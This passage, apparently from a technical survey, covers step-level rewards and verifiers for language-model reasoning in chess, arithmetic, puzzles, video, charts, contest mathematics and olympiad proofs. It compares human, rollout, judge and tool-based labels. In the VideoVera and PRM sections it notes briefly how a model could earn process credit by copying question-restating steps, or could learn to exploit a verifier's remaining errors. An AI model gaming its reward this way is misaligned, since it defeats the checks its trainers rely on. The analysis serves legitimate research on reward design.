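The model seems to use those ratings. When Kim and colleagues changed the order of the win rates in its analysis, its final move changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the version trained only on outcomes. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini as a learned judge of the analysis during training. GPT-4o scored the resulting analyses 2.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.42 for analyses from the model trained with the program. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, so a better one might narrow the gap.

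The program can't score an explanation of why a move is good, such as "this leaves the king without defenders", because the fixed format has no place for it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents a model that plays like a typical grandmaster and explains its plans in ordinary language. Language models graded the explanations for fluency and coherence.

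### The same method on school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The program checked whether each calculation gave the stated result and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. The outcome reward raised accuracy from 0.446 to 0.760 but lowered consistency from 0.821 to 0.621. The share of correct calculations changed little, from 0.638 to 0.658. With step rewards, accuracy was 0.763, consistency 0.889 and the share of correct calculations 0.905.

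The pattern held for consistency but not for arithmetic, which the outcome reward improved slightly. In a second run on the base version of the model, though, arithmetic fell from 0.669 to 0.618 before step rewards raised it to 0.974.

Like the check for engineering problems, the arithmetic check can pass a correct calculation that is the wrong one for the problem. If the model writes 12 × 3 = 36 for a problem about sharing 12 apples among 3 children, the calculation passes, and only the outcome reward penalises the choice of multiplication.

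### Puzzles with a solver at every move

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored a model's actions instead of its claims. They chose three puzzles where a program can work out good moves from any position the model reaches. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the program searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, it uses the unique solution and prefers to fill the cells with the fewest possible digits. In Minesweeper, it calculates the chance of a mine under each square from the visible clues alone. A move the program would choose earns +1, another legal move usually earns 0, and an illegal move or a wrong Sudoku digit earns −1.

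The Minesweeper solver wins only 78.6% of games, since some boards can't be solved without guessing. The least risky guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine. This seems right, because the reward depends on what the player could have known and not on luck. But the scale is coarse, since in Sokoban a harmless detour and a push that permanently traps a box in a corner both earn 0.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved after each kind of training.

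| Training signal | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outcome reward | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Rollout labels | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Solver's step rewards | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

Rollout labels probably did so badly because the untrained model almost never finishes a puzzle, even from a good position.

Part of the gain came from how Yuan and colleagues sampled and compared moves, rather than from better labels. During training, they sampled four moves at each turn and continued from one of the best, which led the model into more promising positions. Without this and a related change to how they compared the moves, success in Sokoban was 22.6%, still well above the outcome reward's 12.2%. They also tested unreliable labels by randomly swapping the rewards for good and merely legal moves. Success in Sokoban fell to 14.6% with 20% of labels swapped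 and was 16.8% with 40% swapped. One wrong label in five was enough to remove most of the advantage over the outcome reward, though the higher figure at 40% is unlikely to mean that more errors help.

The solver doesn't check the model's reasoning, so a model that misreads the clues but still picks a safe square earns the same +1 as one that deduces the square is safe.

Yuan and colleagues also tested simulated customer service, which has no solver. A stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was given the hidden details of each case and proposed three actions at every turn. The model in training earned +1 for matching any of them. A program compared the tool calls, and a language model compared the messages. On airline tasks outside the training set, success rose to 46.4%, compared with 34.8% with an outcome reward. This suggests that an imperfect reference can be useful, but this one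 depends on DeepSeek's judgement, and a sensible action it didn't propose earns nothing.

### Reference traces for video and charts

A program can sometimes build a reference trace from facts that people have already recorded. *VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used existing annotations of videos, such as the positions of objects in a room, the path of a camera and the times at which actions begin. One question asks where the television is for someone standing at the bed and facing the red couch. The stored coordinates put it 0.62 metres behind that person and 2.03 metres to the left, so the trace lists the observer (bed), the facing direction (couch), the target (television), and then back, left and back-left.

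A program finds the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the model's trace and the reference. The process score is 2K / (M + N), where K is the number of steps in that sequence, N is the number in the model's trace, and M is the number in the reference. This score makes up 45% of the reward. Another 40% is for the right answer, 10% for a perfect trace with the right answer, and 5% for the correct format.

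The first three steps of the television trace only repeat the question. A model that copies them and is wrong on the other three has a process score of 6/12, so it gets 0.275 of a possible 1 without using the video. Across the benchmark, 2,800 of the 7,200 reference steps could be found in the question. Step rewards still raised recall of the steps that required the video, from 44.3% with an outcome reward to 47.8%.

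The reference traces look sound. Two people watched the videos for 800 examples without seeing the stored traces, and after settling their disagreements they confirmed 97.4% of them. The overall gains were modest. Answer accuracy rose from 52.3% to 55.8%, and the share of cases with both a perfect trace and the right answer rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. On TOMATO, a separate test of how well models follow motion, the model trained with step rewards scored 35.8%, below the outcome-only version's 38.5%. It sometimes described a single movement as two, which may be because it was trained on routes made of separate turns. Ma and colleagues state that a matching trace doesn't establish that the model reached its answer that way.

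In chart reading, exact checks can stop after the first few steps of a task. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model name the chart type, reconstruct the data table and then derive the answer. A program checks the type and the table against stored values. On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts kept out of training, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 46.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.7% for the original model answering directly.

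The tables, however, had higher error on four of five datasets than when the original model was simply prompted to reason in steps. The share of numbers in the derivations with no support in the true table still fell on all five, including from 31% to 18% on EvoChart. The model may have read the values it needed correctly and the rest of the table badly. But the measure also accepts any number within 5% of any cell, so a value read from the wrong line of the chart can pass.

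The derivation has no exact check. Sinha and colleagues convert each of the first three steps into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same for the remaining text as a whole, and reward similarity to a reference derivation. The similarity score is (1 + cos θ) / 2, where θ is the angle between the two lists, so even text with no measured similarity (cos θ = 0) gets half the credit. "Subtract 14 from 21" and "subtract 21 from 14" will probably score as almost identical, so only the check on the final answer is likely to catch a model that mixes them up.

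## Contest mathematics: steps labelled by people, by sampled continuations and by models

A program can check the final answer to most contest mathematics problems. The steps are harder to check because they have no stored values to compare against, as the engineering problems do, and no engine or solver, as chess and Sudoku do. One problem may have several good solutions, and many steps are deductions rather than calculations. Researchers have therefore taken step labels from people, from continuations that a model samples at each step, and from models used as judges.

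### How people labelled PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the PRM800K dataset. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with one step per line. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Lightman and colleagues did not give them a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

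One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If x is the numerator, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A step that turns this into 5x = 6x − 14 is positive, while one that writes 5x = 6x − 7 is negative. A step that only swaps the two sides of the equation would be neutral, because it is correct but gets no closer to the answer, 14.

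The paper describes "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is an ambiguous one, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the summary of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first description but probably negative under the second.

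The neutral label let Lightman and colleagues wait until they used the PRM to decide whether to count doubtful steps as good or bad. They got the best results by counting them as good. The resulting score is closer to a measure of validity than of utility, since a step isn't marked down for failing to advance the solution.

Collection had two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers compared several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, which had ten rounds, labellers read whole solutions. Before each round, the current PRM ranked a new batch, and labellers mostly received the highest-scoring solutions among those with wrong final answers. The PRM had almost certainly missed an error in each of these, so labelling them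 was likely to improve it. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, although 73.1% of the steps were correct.

To join the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers gave them more test questions, unannounced, as they worked. The 75% threshold allows a fair number of mistakes. The project collected 1,085,590 labels. After the researchers removed the quality checks and the tasks that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

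In the second phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step because Lightman and colleagues wanted a clean comparison with outcome labels. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution. For an incorrect one, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake, while step labels also show where the first mistake is. Stopping there also kept the labelling effort similar for both kinds, because someone who checks a solution without a stored answer has to find the first mistake anyway.

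*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a conceptual reason to stop labelling at the first error. Suppose a step concludes that x = 2 when x is really 3. The next steps may follow from that value by valid algebra and still be false, so a labeller could defend marking them either right or wrong. However, labels that stop at the first error don't show whether the model later corrected itself, which is a limitation for the long, self-correcting traces that reasoning models now write.

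### The early comparisons with outcome labels

A year earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had compared the two kinds of feedback on the school problems in GSM8K, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one step that human raters considered wrong. Some models learned from those of their own solutions that reached the right answer, and others learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer picked one.

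| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
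| People's solutions, then rewards from a scorer trained on final answers | Same scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Models trained only on final answers got almost as many answers right as models that imitated people, but their reasoning was worse. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a scorer trained only on whether answers were right did as well as a PRM trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that this scorer's predictions agreed better with people's step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. This may be because the easiest way to predict a wrong answer on school problems is to spot the wrong step. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to this dataset. Their PRM also learned from step labels on only 1,560 solutions.

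The raters disagreed a lot for problems this easy. The 12.4% in the third row is an average. The figure is 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters flagged it, and 22.8% if one rater is enough. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement because they asked raters to find the first major mistake, which could be either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution, so one label covered both truth and usefulness.

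Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more step labels, and their PRM, a scorer trained on those labels, clearly outperformed a scorer trained on final answers. They left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and measured how often each scorer's top-ranked solution had the right answer. The PRM's did on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, while the scorer trained on final answers was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the scorer trained on final answers 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

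The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, using the large PRM in place of human labellers to train small scorers on identical solutions with only the type of label changed. The scorers trained on step labels still did better. Lightman and colleagues attribute the contrast with Uesato and colleagues' results to the number of labels, since in their own data a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar results. But they never used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about choosing between finished solutions and does not establish that step rewards make a model reason better.

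### Labels from sampled continuations

People are slow and expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) did without them. It used rollout labels instead, which can take two forms:

soft label = share of the continuations that reach the right answer

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

*Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and trained its PRM on the hard labels.

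One problem in ProcessBench is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets n = 28. The right answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we sample eight continuations from the false statement. Six reach 28. In the other two, the model checks the signs, finds that cos 208° is negative while cos 28° is positive, goes back and gets 152. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25. The hard label is 1, so training on it teaches a PRM to score the false identity as a good step.

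If p is the chance that a single continuation succeeds, the hard label comes out as 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^8

For p = 0.25, the chance of passing is 90%, so the false identity would nearly always pass. For p = 0.05, it is 34%. The formula does not depend on whether the step is valid, so a flawed step from which the model recovers one time in twenty has the same chance of passing as a valid step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it one time in twenty.

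In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied the share of continuations that must succeed for a step to count as sound from 1/8 to 7/8, and their PRMs got worse as this threshold rose. A stricter threshold rejects more flawed steps, but it also rejects more sound steps in hard problems, and the second effect evidently did more harm.

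The underlying problem is that the label measures how likely a model is to succeed from a given step. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, distinguish a PRM, which should judge the step itself, from a value model, which predicts the chance of success from there. The same false cosine identity might score 8/8 when a stronger model writes the continuations and 0/8 when a weaker one does.

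*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the location of the first error found using rollouts with the location identified by experts. When the rollout location was too early, the problem was usually one that the sampling model could rarely solve, so the model failed even when continuing from correct steps. When it was too late, the model had typically corrected the first mistake and failed only after more mistakes had accumulated. With a capable Qwen model, these late locations were concentrated in problems that the model usually solved.

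A better model is not necessarily a better labeller. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven models with people's labels on part of PRM800K's test set. The labels matched between 61% and 67% of the time, and general-purpose models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Marking every step correct would have matched people's labels more often, about 73% of the time, if this part of the test set had the same share of correct steps as PRM800K as a whole.

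### The three sources on the same test

Comparing sources of labels requires solutions whose errors are known. ProcessBench contains 3,400 such solutions, written by twelve models for problems ranging from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, which is olympiad-level. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution or recorded that there was none. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, they had reference solutions, because they hesitated too much over the harder problems without them.

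Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict. About 30% of solutions never reached three matching verdicts and were left out. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 66.7% of those from GSM8K and 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH. ProcessBench therefore tests the clearer cases, though some of these were still hard for experts.

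The score is an F1, but it combines different quantities from the F1 for engineering milestones. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which a grader finds the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a grader that approves nearly everything scores low. One process reward model (PRM) trained on Math-Shepherd's labels passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1 is 7.7, while the plain average of the two percentages is 49.5.

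Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each source of labels, producing three process reward models (PRMs). The human labels came from PRM800K. The other two sets of labels covered the same solutions as each other, with one set derived from sampled continuations and the other written by a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if that solution's final answer is right.

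| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data, although all of them came from MATH problems. Rollout labels did best on the school problems and very poorly on the hardest. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on them found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and passed only 54.4% of sound ones. Both weaknesses would be expected if the sampling model often fails to reach the right answer after correct steps and sometimes reaches it after wrong ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4% of the sound solutions but found only 22.3% of the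 errors, so it was too lenient, as the judges were in the engineering test.

The comparison is not fully controlled, since the people labelled different solutions from a different model. ProcessBench also measures agreement with human experts, which may favour a PRM trained on human labels. The result for model-labelled steps also depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Zheng and colleagues asked general models to find the first error, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Labels from a judge like o1-mini could well have worked better than the human ones, and current models are much stronger.

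### Why choosing answers gives a different ranking

Best-of-8 selection reverses the order of the three label sources, but only one percentage point separates the best from the worst. All three PRMs did worse than a plain majority vote over the same eight solutions, which scored 66.2%. At least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of problems, so there was plenty of room to do better. These figures are not good grounds for concluding that rollout labels are better than people's for any purpose.

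Still, Zhang and colleagues give good reasons why a PRM that finds more errors might pick fewer right answers. Suppose that only one of the eight solutions has the right answer and that it contains an invalid step. A PRM that detects the step will probably rank that solution low and pick a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses it may pick the right one. Solutions that reach the right answer despite an invalid step become more common as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, their share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which is the figure Lee and Hockenmaier cite.

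ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of them, averaged over the four problem sets, while the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 3.8%. The lower figure is not surprising, because rollout labelling can hardly mark a step as wrong when that step led to the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen, so these PRMs were largely scoring answers.

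The usual method in best-of-8 selection is to multiply the step scores. This makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, because the product is then roughly the probability that they all are. But a score learned from rollouts estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point. Suppose this chance is 0.5 after the first step of a sound solution, 0.7 after the second and 1.0 after the last. The product is 0.35, which penalises the solution for being difficult, while the last score alone is 1.0. The last score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or judges.

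ProcessBench is the more relevant of the two tests if a step reward is meant to add something to an outcome reward. A program can already check the answer, so a PRM that mostly predicts whether the answer is correct would reward the model twice for the same thing.

### Filtering and correcting rollout labels

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, which suggests using one to check the other. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

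Keeping only the labels on which rollouts and the judge agree helps more when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each wrongly passes 30 of 100 flawed steps. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass 9 steps, both will flag 49, and they will disagree on 42. Dropping the disagreements leaves 58 labels, 9 of them wrong, so the error rate on flawed steps falls from 30% to about 16%. It falls by less if they tend to miss the same steps. Both are likely to pass a flawed step that reads well and leads to the right answer.

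For the final version, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 61.2 of the model used as its judge. It also reached 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, finally beating the majority vote. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, although the two had differed little before. Zhang and colleagues think that noise had hidden the advantage. A soft label below 1 on a sound step trains the PRM to score that step too low, but this matters less when many of the labels are wrong anyway.

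Filtering throws away half or more of the data. Xie and colleagues tried to repair the labels instead. A judge reads each successful continuation and, if it succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question, counts it as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, both successful continuations corrected the false identity, so both would count as failures, and the hard and soft labels would drop to 0. Agreement with people's labels rose to between 67% and 71%, depending on the models, but nearly a third of the labels still differed from people's.

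The judge can only remove false passes. To deal with false flags, Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the corrected labels and used it to score the training steps. Where the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining.

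One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution treats 481 as a prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The PRM trained on raw labels gave that step 40.3, and the final PRM gave it 89.1.

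Letting a PRM overrule its own training labels works if most large disagreements come from bad labels. Xie and colleagues assume this is true once the judge has cleaned the labels. But if the PRM has learned a systematic error, retraining will spread it. The effect on choosing answers was also modest. With solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from majority vote. Xie and colleagues did not use their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model in training could learn to exploit its remaining errors.

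*SCAN* corrects the labels without a judge. It divides the share of successful continuations, c, by the share of attempts in which the same model solves the problem from the beginning, s, and caps the result at 1:

corrected label = min(c / s, 1)

This correction allows for a model that finds the whole problem difficult. If the model solves the problem in half of its attempts and succeeds in half of the continuations from a given step, the step has done no harm and gets a label of 1 instead of 0.5. The false cosine identity, with c = 0.25, would get a corrected label of 0.31 if s were 0.8. But if s were only 0.25, it would get a label of 1, because the model was as likely to succeed after the mistake as before it. Ding and colleagues therefore use only problems that the model solves fairly reliably, and they apply the correction only close to the step where continuations stop succeeding.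 Using labels from small models, they raised their F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

### Checking steps with an outside tool

All of these methods leave the calculations to people or language models, although a calculator would be more reliable for many of them. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution adds nine quiz scores and gets 570. The correct total is 630, but GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted the step.

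The method sends such steps to Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and evaluates formulas. For a step that derives x = 14 from x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660, a language model writes a query to solve the two equations, and the tool returns x = 14 and y = 6. A language model then assesses whether the reply supports the step and gives a verdict v of +1 or −1. The calculation is an executable check, but choosing the question and interpreting the reply require judgement.

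The tool's verdict isn't the final label either. The method explores many solutions as a branching tree and gives step i the value

Q_i = v_i + (weighted average of the verdicts on later steps) + β · F

F is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and β sets how much the answer counts. The sign of the combined value, Q, decides the label. Suppose β is 1, the later steps have equal weights, and the final answer is right. If the tool rejects a step but accepts all the later ones, then Q = −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The rejected step would be labelled correct unless a later filter for inconsistent examples removed it. The formula therefore reintroduces some of the weakness of rollout labels.

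Combining the signals nevertheless helped. With 40,000 examples, the PRM scored 39.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 35.0 when it learned from the tool's verdicts alone and 1.7 when it learned from final answers alone. The 1.7 is weak evidence about outcome labels in general, because an F1 that low means the PRM got almost everything wrong on either the flawed or the sound solutions. It had probably learned to give nearly the same verdict every time.

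With 10,000 examples each, the method scored 35.0 against 25.9 for PRM800K's human labels, but with 40,000 it scored only 39.7 against 39.0. The paper ranks the method first among PRMs trained on automatic labels, ahead of Math-Shepherd, which scored 31.5. That comparison omits the Qwen team's filtered PRM, which had scored 73.5 nine months earlier with far more data.

The tool-only version also accepted an error that a calculator could have caught. A solution for the greatest common factor of 180 and 168 factored 168 as 2³ × 7, omitting a factor of 3, and gave the answer as 252. But 2³ × 7 is 56, and 252 is larger than both of the numbers it is supposed to divide. Wolfram Alpha could have caught either mistake if the model had queried it. The paper nevertheless presents this as a case where tools catch surface errors but miss deeper flaws in the logic.

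## Olympiad proofs graded by experts and trained verifiers

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof instead of a number. These problems have no final answer for a program to compare, so rollout labels are impossible and steps have to be labelled by judgement. A step in a proof must be sufficiently justified as well as true, and people disagree about how much justification is enough.

### How much a proof must justify

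Suppose a student has to prove that n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is never a perfect square when n is greater than 1. A short proof uses Bertrand's postulate, a known theorem which implies that some prime p is greater than n/2 and at most n. The next multiple of p is 2p, which is greater than n, so p is the only number from 1 to n that is divisible by p. It therefore appears exactly once in the prime factorisation of n!. Every prime in the factorisation of a square appears an even number of times, so n! is not a square.

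Two graders can disagree about a solution even when every statement in it is true. If the solution cites a well-known theorem and applies it correctly, one grader may give it full marks. The other may take marks off because most of the argument depends on the theorem, which the solution doesn't prove. Both positions are reasonable, since mathematicians often cite theorems this way but a contest is supposed to test what the contestant can prove.

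Graders have used different standards for cited results and omitted details. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) told annotators to accept a known theorem if its conditions hold and the solution applies its conclusion correctly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric that withholds full marks from a proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it. The rubric doesn't specify whether this includes a textbook theorem like Bertrand's postulate. If a solution says that a second case follows by a similar argument, Hard2Verify's annotators check whether it does and, if so, pass the step. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric gives half marks to a generally correct proof that leaves out details.

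Experts disagree even with detailed marking schemes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.76. None of the models tested reached 0.70 with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

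### Hard2Verify and inherited errors

Hard2Verify is a benchmark of 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and divided them into 1,860 steps. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions but were told that other approaches could also be valid. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review, and the project took over 500 hours. The annotators judged 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong.

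Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if the step was otherwise correct. In their example, the first step is 1 + 1 = 3, and the second adds 5 to that result and gets 8. The second step is also wrong, although its addition is correct. Many school examiners instead follow a convention called "error carried forward", under which a student who makes a mistake and then continues correctly loses marks only once.

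A geometry problem shows how the rule changes the labels. A rectangle with sides 6 and 8 lies inside a circle that passes through its corners, and we want the area inside the circle but outside the rectangle. The correct answer is 25π − 48. Suppose a model miscalculates the diagonal, which should be 10:

| Step | Judged on its own | Hard2Verify's rule | Stopping at the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
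| 1. The diagonal is a diameter of the circle | Right | Right | Right |
| 2. The diagonal is √(6² + 8²) = 12 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. The circle's area is therefore 36π | Right | Wrong | No label |
| 4. The rectangle's area is 6 × 8 = 48 | Right | Right | No label |
| 5. The area we want is 36π − 48 | Right | Wrong | No label |

One mistake makes three steps wrong here, so the benchmark's 780 wrong steps contain fewer than 780 separate mistakes. The same mistake in the last step would have made only that step wrong. Step 4 is still right, so annotators also have to work out which later steps depend on a mistake. A verifier that judges each step on its own would find the mistake but disagree with the labels on steps 3 and 5.

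A missing case has no step of its own to mark, so the annotators follow a further convention for omissions. If the proof as a whole omits a case, they mark its last step wrong. If the gap is in an intermediate result, they mark as wrong the step that states the result and every step that depends on it.

Pandit and colleagues chose the strict rule because a competition solution must be entirely correct to earn full marks. The rule suits readers who want to know which statements to rely on, but it is less useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong or judging how serious a mistake is. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. They did this because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the error that invalidates the proof.

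### Verifiers that accept nearly every step

The table shows results for some of the verifiers that Pandit and colleagues tested in 2025. The last column is the F1 score used for ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Right steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | F1 on first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
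| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

The weaker verifiers passed nearly every step. Passing all of them would match 58% of the annotators' labels.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of the filtered PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on this benchmark. Likely causes of the drop are harder problems, subtler mistakes by stronger models, and a PRM whose training labels depended partly on reaching a known answer. The rule about inherited errors can't explain it, because the rule doesn't change which step is the first wrong one. Pandit and colleagues tuned each PRM's threshold for calling a step wrong on 100 of the benchmark's own solutions, so 37.3 is probably a little high.

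Even a relatively strong open verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted some claims that had too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning helped. With gpt-oss-120B, raising the effort setting from low to high increased the F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over several quick verdicts from a smaller model made almost no difference. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, give a plausible reason, which is that any single reading is unlikely to find a subtle error. They therefore reject a proof if even one reading finds a fault. If a reading catches a flaw with probability q, then n independent readings catch it with probability

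1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of eight readings has a 30% chance of catching the flaw (q = 0.3), at least one catches it 94% of the time, but a majority catches it only about 6% of the time. If each reading wrongly rejects a sound proof 3% of the time, at least one of eight will reject it 22% of the time. Readings by the same model aren't really independent, so the actual gain will be smaller.

Newer models are better at finding errors. In May 2026, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*). This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but it also flagged more sound steps than a single run would. The figures in the table come from single runs, so they aren't comparable with this one. Small models are still weak at finding errors. *The Hidden Signal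 of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity to make its verdicts more or less strict, and even with this adjustment an 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of only 33.4.

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues reported results on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, for an F1 of 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected only 37.9%, so some leading models were still far too lenient. The proofs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had selected ones on which a model gave conflicting verdicts across repeated attempts.

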